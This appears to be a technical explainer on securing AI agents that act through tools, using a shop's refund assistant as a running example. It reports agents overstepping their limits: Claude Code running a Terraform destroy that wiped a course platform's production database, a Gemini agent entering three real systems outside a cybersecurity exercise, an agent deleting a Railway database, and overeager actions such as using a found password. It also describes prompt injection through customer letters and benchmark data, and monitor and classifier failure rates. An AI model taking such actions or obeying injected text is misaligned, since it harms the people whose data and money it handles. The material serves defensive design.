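The full policy also needs entries for functions that only read data. Without an ownership rule on the order search, the assistant couldn't refund another customer's order but could still reveal that customer's address.

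Testing the policy requires two accounts and repeated attempts. Assaraf's team tries injected text, disguised commands and sequences of steps that lead to the same forbidden result. A test passes only if nothing changes outside the system and the log records what the agent attempted.

### Narrow rights and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a component only the rights its task requires. A payment provider's general key might allow charges, refunds and transfers to any bank account, even if the assistant only needs to issue refunds. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of giving agents broad credentials that work for anyone who copies them.

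The gate can instead request a credential for one refund on one order, valid for a minute. A stolen copy would work only for that refund and would soon expire. This protection depends on the credential issuer checking each request and the payment system enforcing the limits. *aiAuthZ* adds a broker that keeps secrets off the agent's machine.

Short credential lifetimes are meant to limit the damage when another control fails, but measurements of how much they help are hard to find. They don't replace the authorization policy, because a one-minute credential for the wrong order still allows a refund on the wrong order. Each new credential may also add a network request.

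### Rule languages: AgentSpec and Progent

A team can write its policy in ordinary code, but a policy written in a small language made for rules is easier to review, and software can analyse it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule specifies an event, the conditions to check and the response. In the paper's example, the user must confirm before an agent transfers money to anyone outside the family. The shop's version would run before each refund, check whether the order belongs to someone else and stop the agent if it does. Rules can also run when the agent finishes, which would help catch a refund that it promised but never issued.

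AgentSpec guarantees that a rule runs whenever its event occurs, regardless of the model's reasoning. The guarantee holds only if the software detects the event and the code for the conditions is correct. An action that no rule covers goes ahead, so a forgotten rule leaves a function unprotected.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks any call that no rule allows. An LLM writes rules for each task from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers more information. For the broken kettle, the LLM might first allow the agent to search the customer's orders and refund any of them. Once the search has found the kettle, the LLM could narrow the refund rule to order 10482213.

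An LLM that writes security rules can fall for injected text too, so Progent checks each revision with ordinary code. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If the attached letter leads the LLM to add order 10482231, the solver finds that call and the revision needs approval. The agent's rights can therefore shrink without approval but can't grow. In tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

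Progent assumes the user is honest, which a shop can't assume about its customers. If a customer asked for a refund on a stranger's order, the LLM might write a rule that allowed it. Progent also accepts fixed rules that take priority over the ones the LLM writes, and the ownership rule should be one of these.

### Signed authorization: Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking an agent's rights before each tool call. The passport is a digitally signed file that lists what the agent may do and its limits, for example $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. The framework that runs the agent pauses every tool call and sends it to be checked. The check denies the call in any of these cases:

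- The passport is invalid or suspended.
- The passport doesn't list the type of action.
- No policy covers that type of action.
- The agent's verification level is too low.
- A rule in the policy forbids the call.

The same call with the same passport and policy always gets the same decision, and the system signs a record of each decision. The signatures make changes to the limits or the log detectable. These guarantees depend on the framework never skipping the check and the signing keys staying secret. The specification includes escalation to a person, but the reference software doesn't implement it yet.

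A signed policy can still lack a necessary check. The sample refund policy tests only the amount, currency and reason code, so it would approve a €49.99 refund on another customer's order if those three fields were valid. Its rules can't query a database, so the shop's software would have to look up the order's owner and add that to the request before the check. This lookup matters far more than the signature for the finding about another customer's order.

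### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and FIDES

The designs described so far assess an action by what it would do. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) treats information-flow control as a separate family of defences. These defences track which data influenced an action, much as PACT tracks the origin of each argument.

CaMeL and FIDES both build on a pattern from the programmer Simon Willison, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A second model, which can't call tools, reads that text. The planning model receives only a name for the customer's letter, such as `letter_1`, which it can pass to the second model with a question.

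Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduce Microsoft's FIDES, which attaches two labels to all data. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If a reply *z* draws on *x* and *y*, then

$$\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

For example, a customer's order may be read by the customer and staff, but a supplier contract only by staff. A reply based on the order and the contract may therefore go only to staff.

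Before a consequential action such as a refund, FIDES checks that the decision came from a context free of untrusted text. When the reading model is asked "Which item is broken?", constrained decoding can limit its answer to the items on the order. A hidden instruction in the letter might change that answer, but it couldn't start a refund on another order. If the planning model opens the letter itself, its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer issue refunds without approval.

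CaMeL doesn't offer that choice. Its plan can't depend on what the tools return while the agent is running, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. CaMeL also checks the permissions on each tool's parameters, according to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026). An assistant built this way could summarize the letter for staff but couldn't choose its next steps by reading it.

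If the labels and policies are right, these designs guarantee that injected text can't trigger a forbidden action. They also assume that the tools, the planning model and the user are trustworthy. An order number typed by a customer therefore counts as trusted data, even if it is a stranger's or she mistyped her own, so the shop would still need the ownership rule.

*The LLMbda Calculus* warns that information-flow systems often relax their guarantee to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine exactly where they do so. For example, a designer might treat a yes-or-no answer from the reading model as trusted because it carries so little information, even though the answer to "Does the letter show that the item is broken?" could be worth €2,400 to the letter's writer.

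### What the tests measured

Researchers tested Progent and FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data for banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Progent was also tested on ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent. The AgentSpec row below comes from tests of a robot agent given openly dangerous instructions, and the passport row comes from a contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorized transfers.

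| Design and test | Attacks or hazards that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, robot | 0%, down from as much as 79% in one category | 54.3%, down from 58.6% | About 1 ms per check |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About the same | Not reported |
| Progent, ASB | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About the same | Not reported |
| Open Agent Passport, contest | 0%, compared with 74.6% under a loose policy | Not reported | 53 ms |
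| FIDES, AgentDojo | 0% | 8% to 16% more than a basic agent under policy checks | More tokens |

AgentSpec shows that the mechanism works, but not that a team could foresee every hazard, because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the dataset's descriptions of the risks. They also tested a coding agent, where the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs and a check took about 3 milliseconds. The agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds per task, so nobody would notice the delay.

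Progent's results are more impressive because the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's rights, as a careless user might. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The figures in the table come from GPT-4o, an older model that was easily misled by injected text. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any defence and 0.5% with Progent. Unfortunately, the results don't include the delay Progent adds, even though it needs extra LLM calls to write and revise its rules.

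The passport's score of 0% on 879 attempts is not very informative, because a gate that refused every request would have scored the same. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the software, describes the strict policy as having "zero capabilities" and a $0 limit. The loose policy's results are more informative. The banking model declined to propose a transfer in 202 of 788 attempts, so the model itself stopped about a quarter of them. The 53 milliseconds exclude network time to the company's servers, and running the check locally took 174 milliseconds.

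FIDES stopped every attack only when its policy checks were on. Hiding untrusted text in variables wasn't enough by itself. The 8% gain is for GPT-4o and the 16% gain is for o1, a reasoning model. Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, report that designs like FIDES and CaMeL complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than agents without such restrictions. This is compatible with the gains because the baselines differ. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL and FIDES both report strong results on AgentDojo.

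### Incomplete policies

A gate enforces its policy even if the policy is bad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection to Progent, whose guarantee depends on its rules being correct and complete, though people can easily get them wrong.

Rules written by an LLM can still be too narrow or too broad. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some recognized only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples, so the agent could still delete similar ones. For the robot, o1 turned a vague warning about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

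The usual advice, to deny by default, works for missing rules but not for rules that allow too much. When a rule is missing, the gate blocks a legitimate request, and staff learn about it from the log or a customer complaint. But a policy that permits refunds up to €200 and omits the ownership condition looks complete, and nothing in the log would reveal the mistake. For each rule that allows something, a reviewer should therefore ask who else could use it.

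### Permitted actions that are still wrong

The assistant can also do harm through permitted actions, for example by refunding a toaster when the broken item was a kettle. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks from their tests because the attacks only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The agent was permitted to book either hotel, so no permission rule could distinguish the two bookings.

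Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. Eight refunds of €190 come to €1,520, and none of them reaches the €200 limit for escalation. The current Open Agent Passport evaluates each call separately, though a draft of the next version keeps running totals. The shop can do the same by adding up each customer's refunds for the day and escalating once the total passes €300.

A gate limits the size of such a loss but does not prevent every mistake. With that daily limit, an assistant that accepts every false claim can pay out at most €300 per customer per day before a person reviews the case. Argument validators have to catch errors such as selecting the wrong toaster.

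### Rules that stop useful work

Assaraf told Help Net Security that a rule requiring human approval for every action on live systems was safe, but it stopped agents from running routine diagnostic checks and made them nearly useless during incidents. He now recommends letting approved read-only queries run automatically, checking reversible changes more strictly, and reserving human approval for actions that are irreversible or could have widespread effects.

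Kolluri and colleagues reply that the lost tasks partly reflect an unfair comparison. Tests of FIDES and CaMeL count a task as failed if a rule blocks it, while the unprotected agent may do anything. In practice, a company would make the unprotected agent ask a person before most consequential actions. The researchers therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, and count the approvals needed for all the tasks it completes.

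On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Prudentia, an agent that is given the rules in advance and plans around them, completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were allowed. This seems a fair way to compare the designs, but it assumes that a person would grant each approval and doesn't test whether people approve the right actions.

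### Actions that never reach the gate

These guarantees hold only if the agent's actions pass through the gate. He and Yu state this as a formal assumption. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that one version of Progent, which runs as a separate proxy, can't check tools built into the agent. If the shop's assistant could run its own code on a server with direct access to the payment system, it could issue refunds without the gate checking them against the refund policy.

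Network limits and lists of permitted targets close such routes, but they can't replace the gate because they don't include business rules. In an example from Uchibeke, an agent with a limit of $100 per payment tries to charge $500. A sandbox that isolates the agent from most of the network lets the charge through because the payment service is a permitted destination.

In a 2026 incident involving Google's Gemini, a setup mistake left an agent connected to the internet during a cybersecurity exercise that should have been closed off, according to Assaraf's account in Help Net Security. The agent got into three real systems outside the exercise before it detected the error and stopped. Assaraf says the missing controls were network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and an independent check before each action. He runs a company that builds such controls, so he has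 an interest in this diagnosis, but any one of the first three might well have kept the agent out.

The shop's payment system should accept requests only from the gate, and the test version of the assistant should have a key that works only on test accounts. With these precautions, if someone sets up a test incorrectly, the refund fails and no real customer's money moves.

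## Dry runs and undo

A staff member asks the assistant to refund the delivery charge on Monday's late parcels, of which there were four. The assistant leaves the date out of its filter, which then selects all 4,000 late parcels in the shop's records. Each refund passes every check described so far: the order exists, the customer paid €4.95 for delivery, the staff member may refund delivery charges, and the amount is far below €200. Together, the refunds would cost €19,800 instead of €19.80.

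Nothing in the tool call looks wrong, because its effect depends on what the database contains. In a shop that had opened on Monday, the same filter would select the right four orders. Software can catch the mistake only by working out what the call would do before it takes effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent's cleanup command deletes a large number of files. All the files are in a folder the agent is allowed to change, so a sandbox would let the command run. The paper's system holds the deletions back, counts them and cancels them if there are too many.

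### The 4,000 refunds, step by step

A dry run reports an action's effects without making them. For the delivery refunds, it works like this:

1. Code runs the filter as a search and saves the list of matching orders.
2. Code computes the change to each order, here from €0 refunded to €4.95, and adds side effects such as 4,000 confirmation emails.
3. Code compares the totals with the shop's limits. If the largest batch of refunds in the past year covered 38 orders, a limit of 50 would be reasonable.
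4. The system shows the difference between the current and proposed records. It can return this to the assistant, which may then correct its filter, or show it to a person for approval.
5. After approval, code refunds exactly the orders on the saved list. It doesn't run the filter again.

A limit on the number of orders stops this batch but would miss a filter that selected 12 parcels instead of four. The shop can catch smaller mistakes by having the staff member pick the date in a form and checking every order on the list against that date. The summary should also show the range of dates, because the staff member would notice the missing date much faster from "Late parcels from March 2023 to October 2026" than from 4,000 rows of order numbers.

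### Four ways to produce a preview

The shop can get a preview from the service that performs the action, from a database transaction, from a test copy or from a language model's prediction.

| Method | How it works | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Native dry-run mode | The service processes the request but changes nothing | It may check only whether the call would succeed |
| Transaction | The database makes the changes provisionally, then keeps or cancels them | It doesn't cover emails or payments outside the database |
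| Test copy | The action runs on duplicate data | The copy may be out of date or lack connected services |
| Simulation by a language model | A model predicts the result | The prediction may be plausible and wrong |

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Amazon's cloud service AWS and Kubernetes have dry-run modes, which test whether a call would succeed. That alone wouldn't help here, since all 4,000 refunds would succeed. The paper suggests that services also show users what a call would change, so that users can approve the changes first.

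A transaction gives an exact count of changed rows, but the refund function may also call the payment provider, and cancelling the transaction doesn't cancel that call. A test copy can also trigger real calls if it is still connected to the payment provider. If the copy dates from Sunday night, it won't contain Monday's late deliveries, so a correct filter would select nothing from it.

Simulating an action with a language model is useful when a service has no preview. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". A model first predicts the next page, and the agent changes its plan if the predicted page shows an unintended charge.

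Code can check parts of such a prediction. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a model proposes an action's effects, and software applies them to a copy of the current state. The standard settings accept effects that have the right format and break no new constraint. A prediction that the filter will refund four orders would pass, because four refunds are possible. If the software rejects the effects, it discards them but keeps the model's description of the result, so an agent could still read that the refunds had gone through.

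In *Gecko* (2026), an agent rehearses a series of tool calls in a simulated environment, gets feedback, and starts again from the same point if it fails. The assistant that then does the real task has instructions to check any simulated or outdated values with real tools. The shop has no reason to simulate anything for the refund batch, because an ordinary database search gives the real number of orders.

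### The deleted course database

In late February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses, while using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He was working with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. Its `plan` command previews changes, `apply` makes them, and `destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file.

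Grigorev describes the sequence in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was adding a second website to the same Terraform project, against Claude Code's advice. The state file was still on his old laptop, so the plan listed about 100 new resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off permission prompts, and the agent began applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number.

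Grigorev stopped the agent and asked it to show him a list of the duplicates it had just created and then delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one for the live platform. It then suggested running `destroy` instead of deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap and let it go ahead.

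The command deleted the live network, the servers and a database that held two and a half years of students' work, according to *Claude Code détruit 2,5 ans de données en production en un instant*. It also deleted the automatic backups. AWS had kept a hidden copy, which took about a day to restore.

A limit of ten changes would have stopped the first mistake, since the preview correctly listed about 100. It might not have stopped the second if Grigorev had raised the limit to clean up the duplicates. For that mistake, code could have compared the `destroy` preview with the list of duplicates and rejected anything not on the list, including the live database.

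In a post-mortem quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database*, Grigorev wrote that he had "treated plan, apply, and destroy as something that could be delegated". He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He has turned on deletion protection and exports a nightly backup to separate storage. In the interview he says an agent shouldn't be able to reach a production database at all, though he accepts that risk on his own small project.

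### When the data changes after the preview

Grigorev's list of duplicates did not show what `destroy` would delete, because the state file had changed in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. It can also occur when the agent makes no mistake. For example, a colleague might refund one of Monday's parcels by hand while the batch is waiting for approval, so the customer would get €4.95 twice.

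A version check prevents this. Each order has a version number that goes up with every change, and the saved plan includes the number from the preview. The update then applies only if the number is still the same:

```
UPDATE orders SET delivery_refund = 495, version = 8
WHERE id = 10482213 AND version = 7
```

If someone has changed the order, no row matches and the update changes nothing. The database compares and updates in one step, so no other change can occur between the two. Code should send the payment request only after the update succeeds.

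A version check can be too strict for large batches. Suppose a carrier strike leaves the shop owing 4,000 refunds, and each order has a 0.1% chance of changing during the review. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 98%, compared with 0.4% for a batch of four. If one changed order cancelled the whole plan, the batch would almost never run. The shop can instead skip the changed orders and preview them again later. It shouldn't do this when the actions in the batch depend on each other, as when stock moves from one warehouse to another.

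The check also misses changes in other records. If the carrier corrects a delivery time in its own database, the shop's order keeps the same version number, so the check passes and the refund goes out for a parcel that arrived on time.

The alternative is a lock, which stops everyone else from changing a record until the task is finished. If the orders were locked during the review, a customer couldn't cancel hers until the reviewer finished. Chen and colleagues' system takes locks only when it moves approved changes into the real files, and it first confirms that those changes still match the saved plan. It always takes the locks in the same order, so two tasks can't each hold a file that the other is waiting for.

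Controls around the agent seem to help less than a check inside the database. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) wrote 66 tasks to test for time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws and tried three remedies: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts. Together, the three reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

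Web pages are harder still, because an agent can't lock someone else's site. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a page can change after a browser agent chooses a button but before it clicks. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this flaw is common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents.

### Acting first and checking the result

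Patil and colleagues argue for letting the agent act and having a person check the result. They say people find it hard to predict what code or a tool call will do, but much easier to judge the outcome. Their system, GoEX, makes this less risky by offering an undo where possible and limiting the damage elsewhere.

A runtime can undo a database change in two ways. With versioning, the database holds the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees that the change can be undone cleanly, but it slows the database down and can keep other users waiting. With reversal, the change takes effect immediately, and an LLM writes a second command to undo it. This avoids the wait, but the second command may be wrong.

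GoEX tests the undo command on a small database that the LLM also writes. For the shop, the model might undo "mark all late parcels as refunded" with "mark all late parcels as not refunded". If 300 of those customers had received proper refunds last year, the undo would erase the record of those refunds. A test database with no earlier refunds wouldn't reveal the problem. Saving each record's old value before the change would prevent this.

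GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals for calls to outside services. If an action isn't in the table, the LLM suggests a reversal, and the system records whether it worked. The design allows for the LLM being wrong once for each new action. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

Where no undo exists, GoEX limits which accounts the agent can use. It searches the user's request for the names of services and supplies credentials only for those. This text match could grant access the task doesn't need, since "Tell Anna on Slack that I'll check my email later" contains the word "email" but requires only Slack. The 2024 paper presents a design and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the generated undo commands work.

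The researchers acknowledge that checking afterwards doesn't suit everything. They would taste a cake rather than check its recipe, but they might prefer to check the process behind an audit report. Whether a later check is enough largely depends on whether someone sees the result before it does harm. The shop could let the assistant rewrite product descriptions and review them an hour later, but by then the 4,000 refunds would be on their way to customers' banks. It could also release a large batch in stages. If the shop sends ten refunds and code checks them before any more go out, a bad filter costs at most €49.50.

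### Rollback systems in 2025 and 2026

Few agent systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of these mechanisms restore only the agent's own memory, so even fewer can reverse a payment or a deletion.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rewinding the conversation isn't enough to undo an agent's actions, because removing messages from the prompt doesn't reverse a file change or recall a request. The agent's saved memory also needs cleaning up, or the agent may later read there that it issued a refund, even though the shop has since cancelled it.

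*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback. The tool's only input is the reason for the request, and it can't change anything by itself. An agent that hasn't detected that its filter is wrong has no reason to call the tool, so the tool complements a limit on batch size but can't replace one.

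Chen and colleagues' Cordon delays the effects of a whole task. File changes go into a temporary copy that only the agent can see, and messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end, code checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards both. Checking everything together can catch a secret that the agent read in one step, summarized in another and put into a message in a third.

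Cordon was tested on 45 risky workflows, nine of which involved mass deletion. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were built around the five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the result does show that counting staged deletions works when the limit is right. In a separate test of five failed tasks, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks on whether work could resume passed.

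Rollback can cause new errors. Suppose the assistant refunds a kettle and then crashes, and the software restores it to a point before the refund. The assistant no longer has a record of the refund, so it issues another. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of a $500 bank transfer. After the restart, the model writes a different reference number, so the bank treats the repeat as a new transfer. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey ensured that an outside action happened exactly once. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrated a double payment and two other attacks on real agent software.

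ACRFence keeps a log of outside effects and checks it after a restart. The shop can also attach an idempotency key to each refund, a label that lets the payment provider recognize a repeated request. Ordinary code should build the key from the order number and item, because a model might write a different one on each attempt. This works only if the provider honours the key, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that all the recovery systems it compares depend on how the outside service behaves.

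### Payments, messages and disclosed data

Once an action has taken effect outside the shop's systems, the shop can only compensate for it with a second action. If all 4,000 refunds go out, 3,996 customers each receive €4.95 they weren't owed, a total of €19,780.20. The shop would have to ask each customer to return the money, and some would refuse or never answer. Collecting each €4.95 may well cost more than that, so the shop would probably accept the loss.

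Deleting a message doesn't help if the recipient has already read it, and a correction can add to the confusion. Disclosing data is even harder to undo because the recipient may have copied it. If the assistant reveals a password, the shop can change it, but there is no equivalent remedy for revealing a customer's home address.

A delay before an action becomes final gives people time to cancel it. In 2026, a coding agent deleted a database belonging to a customer of the cloud company Railway. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through Railway's website already took 48 hours to become final, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both. The shop could likewise hold large refund batches and their emails for an hour, but that helps only if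 someone looks at the batch within that hour.

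## Human approval for risky actions

A café owner reports that six coffee machines arrived with cracked water tanks, and the assistant refunds the full €2,400 before anyone has looked at the claim. The order is hers and the amount matches what she paid, so every automatic check passes. The shop has too few refunds of this size to calibrate a fraud check, so the claim is better judged by a member of staff, who can phone the customer, ask the carrier about the delivery or notice that two photos show the same machine.

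Approval also makes someone answerable for the payment. In a 2026 announcement with the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico, IBM argues that older access systems assume a person logs in and then acts. An agent with valid credentials, IBM says, can take a serious action that nobody reviewed. A named approver fixes this only if she has the time, the evidence and the authority to refuse, because otherwise she takes the blame for a decision the software made.

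### Which actions to hold

In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB proposes deciding which actions need human approval based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A bank might ask a person to approve a large transfer to a new recipient but let an agent assemble documents alone. The shop should also consider how many people or records an action affects and how different it is from anything the shop has done before.

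| Proposed action | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €49.99 for a kettle, with a photo of the damage | Small and familiar | Goes ahead |
| Rewrite a product description | Easy to undo | Goes ahead, staff check later |
| Refund €2,400 on one order | Harm, and the money is hard to recover | Approval |
| Email 4,000 customers | Reach, and nobody can unsend it | Approval |
| Refund €90 to an account the customer has never used | Novelty | Approval |
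| Refund €120 when the photo shows a different product | Uncertainty | Approval |

A user's request can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a group of shared servers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. An agent's stated confidence is a poor warning sign, as Moon's tests showed, but the shop's code can check for missing evidence or for two orders that fit the request.

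As with rollback requests, the assistant won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, so ordinary code has to decide which actions to hold.

A rough calculation can set the amount above which approval pays. If *p* is the chance that a refund is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, *L* the money the shop would lose and *c* the cost of the review, approval is worthwhile when

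$$p\,q\,L > c$$

Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer catches half of those, and each review takes two minutes of her time, which costs €1. Approval then saves more than it costs for refunds above €1/(0.02 × 0.5) = €100. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out the customer's wait and the good refunds that the reviewer refuses.

### One approval, from proposal to payment

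For the coffee machines, a sound approval works like this:

1. Code freezes the action. It saves the function, order, items, amount and destination, and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of these values changes.
2. Code writes the approval request from the shop's own records.
3. The system sends the request to a named member of staff, who logs in under her own account. If a colleague asked the assistant for the refund, that colleague can't also approve it.
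4. The request expires after four hours. If nobody answers, no money moves and the case goes to another member of staff.
5. After approval, the authorization gate recomputes the fingerprint, confirms that the order hasn't changed and issues the refund once.

The reviewer sees this:

```
Refund:     €2,400.00 for 6 coffee machines at €400.00
Order:      10491766, delivered 2 October
Pay to:     the card used for the order
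Change:     refunded so far €0.00 -> €2,400.00
Evidence:   3 photos, attached
            carrier's delivery record: no damage noted
Held for:   amount above €200
Assistant's reason: "All six machines have cracked tanks."
Expires:    today, 16:00
```

She opens the photos, which show only two of the machines. The right refund may be €800, so she asks the café owner for pictures of the other four. If two turn out to be broken, the assistant has to make a new proposal with a new fingerprint. The reviewer shouldn't edit the amount directly, because the new figure would skip the argument checks.

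The assistant's own explanation is labeled and comes near the end because a persuasive justification could lead the reviewer to approve a bad action. Anthropic's engineers hide the agent's messages from the model that checks its actions for the same reason. A human reviewer needs to know why the assistant proposed the refund, but she should see the records first.

IBM and its partners send the approval request through a channel separate from the agent's session. In their example, the approver taps a hardware key to confirm the request "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The tap shows that a particular person was present, which matters if someone later disputes the payment. She may still have approved the transfer without examining it, since an amount and a name alone would give her little to examine.

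### Reviewer time and waiting time

Suppose the assistant takes 2,000 actions a day, the shop holds 5% of them for approval, and each review takes two minutes. That's 100 reviews and 200 minutes of work a day. Holding 10% would take 400 minutes, most of an eight-hour day.

Waiting time grows much faster. If requests arrive at random and review times vary a lot around their average *s*, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before one reviewer starts on a request:

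$$\text{wait} = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the day she spends reviewing. At 200 of 480 minutes, the wait is 1.4 minutes. At 400 minutes, it is 10 minutes, seven times as long. If the shop held 12% of actions, the reviews would fill the whole day and the queue would keep growing. The reviewer could keep up only by spending less time on each request, and the log would still show a full set of approvals.

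Human oversight can also be expensive. Pan's article says McKinsey found that it made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for tokens. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, the source of these figures, says that tokens "frequently" account for 20% to 25% and gives no sample or method, so the figures are best read as a consultancy's rough estimate. They also exclude fixed costs, such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

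An agent can be a good investment even when oversight makes up a large share of its cost. In McKinsey's illustration of a bank that opens accounts, two to four teams of people supervise five to seven agents, yet the cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10% to 20% of such runs, and recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review. For the shop, asking customers to photograph every damaged item would probably save more in staff time than a cheaper model would save in tokens.

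### How often people catch a bad action

Most of the available evidence comes from Claude Code, the coding agent involved in the deleted course database. By default, it used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's engineers reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A 97% approval rate for commands can't show whether people were paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were safe. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But a developer can reject a harmless plan because she wants a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Users' settings are better evidence of annoyance. A quarter of interactive sessions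 start with the permission prompts switched off.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

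The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Some of the decline may also reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The early figure is still more worrying for anyone planning an approval step, because about five in six testers approved the command before they had tired of prompts.

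More time doesn't guarantee a good review either, as the invented references that survived journal review show.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop's approvals are worth their cost only for amounts above about €370, up from €100. The shop's reviewer has an easier job than the testers did, because she sees photos and prices instead of a line of code. But the shop would have to test her catch rate before relying on it.

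### A classifier in place of most prompts

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most of the approvals. According to Anthropic's engineers, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since developers can review and reverse such edits. A language model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the folder. It compares each action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

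The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about the actions that the first stage flagged. The engineers measured both kinds of error:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
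| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. With these error rates, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions. The agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way, so a false block typically leads to one retry. This many false blocks would be a poor result if each one interrupted someone, but Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

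In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user's request as consent to it. A developer who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

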